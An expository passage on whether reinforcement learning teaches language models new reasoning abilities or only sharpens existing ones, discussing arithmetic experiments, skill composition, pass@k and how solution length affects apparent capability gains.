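The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it mainly sharpened models that had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When applied directly to a pretrained model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 32 attempts may be too few to tell whether it taught a new ability, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

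### Choosing a method or inventing one

Researchers can control which methods a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did this with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where counting returns to 0 after 10. They gave each number a scrambled name so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on ordinary sums.

Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3 (modulo 11). Working forwards suits these problems. Other problems gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards.

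The researchers first taught different copies of the model to work forwards, backwards or either way at random. All of the copies got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, but the models taught both methods reached at least 95% because they had learned which method to use for which problem. Reinforcement learning also made the methods more reliable, but the researchers saw no new method appear.

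This is close to the task-selection view of prompting, except that the selection happens through training. Most of the improvement came from switching from a random choice of method to the right one, even though each model could already use both methods.

The evidence on combining skills is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, raising accuracy on one kind of pattern problem from 6% to 22%. The training did not help with problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) had more success by training models on pairs of problems in which one required the answer to the other. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights got 69.4% right, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.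 For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

The dispute continued through 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what is already in the original model's distribution. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that such training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how its activations represent arithmetic errors. The evidence fits this view fairly well for short runs of reinforcement learning on small models, but is much less clear for the leading models. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion weights, and Chen's and Cai's groups used models with 7 or 8 billion, while leading developers now spend a large part of their training budgets on reinforcement learning.

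### Once in two thousand attempts

For the hardest competition problems, Yue and colleagues picked out correct solutions from 2,048 attempts by the original model. Whether the model already had the ability depends on how rarely it can succeed and still count as having it. As they acknowledge, choosing tokens at random would eventually produce any solution. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a particular 100-token solution would appear about once in 10⁴⁵⁰ attempts, and nobody would say that a random process knew the mathematics.

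These cases differ in how much information is needed to pick out the answer, so whether an ability was "already there" is a matter of degree. Picking one of 2,048 attempts takes 11 bits, but picking the right string of 100 random tokens takes about 1,500. In the first case, the original model supplied nearly all the information, and a checker had to add only the remaining 11 bits.

It also matters whether the same help works on other problems. Someone who guesses on ten four-option questions will get them all right about once in a million attempts. Telling the guesser which attempt succeeded won't help with the next ten questions. If one short instruction or a few examples make a model succeed on a whole class of new problems, it is much more plausible that the model had a general ability it seldom used.

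Pass@k also depends heavily on the length of a solution. Suppose that a model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and that training raises this to 95%:

| Steps in the solution | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 60% |
| 50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | 8% |

The original model would catch up on the ten-step problem after a few thousand attempts, so training would seem only to have sharpened an existing ability. It would never catch up in practice on the fifty-step problem, so the ability would look new, even though training made exactly the same change to each step. Part of the dispute over reinforcement learning may come from treating a change in reliability as a yes-or-no question. The trained model can do more in both cases, even if it learned no new kind of step.

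The number of attempts also matters for safety tests. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts is useful to someone who can check outputs automatically, as is possible with many programs, but almost useless to someone who has only one attempt or can't recognise the right answer. A test that samples each question once will miss the risk from people who can check many outputs, and so will a test with thousands of samples if the testers never try the prompt that would have made success common.
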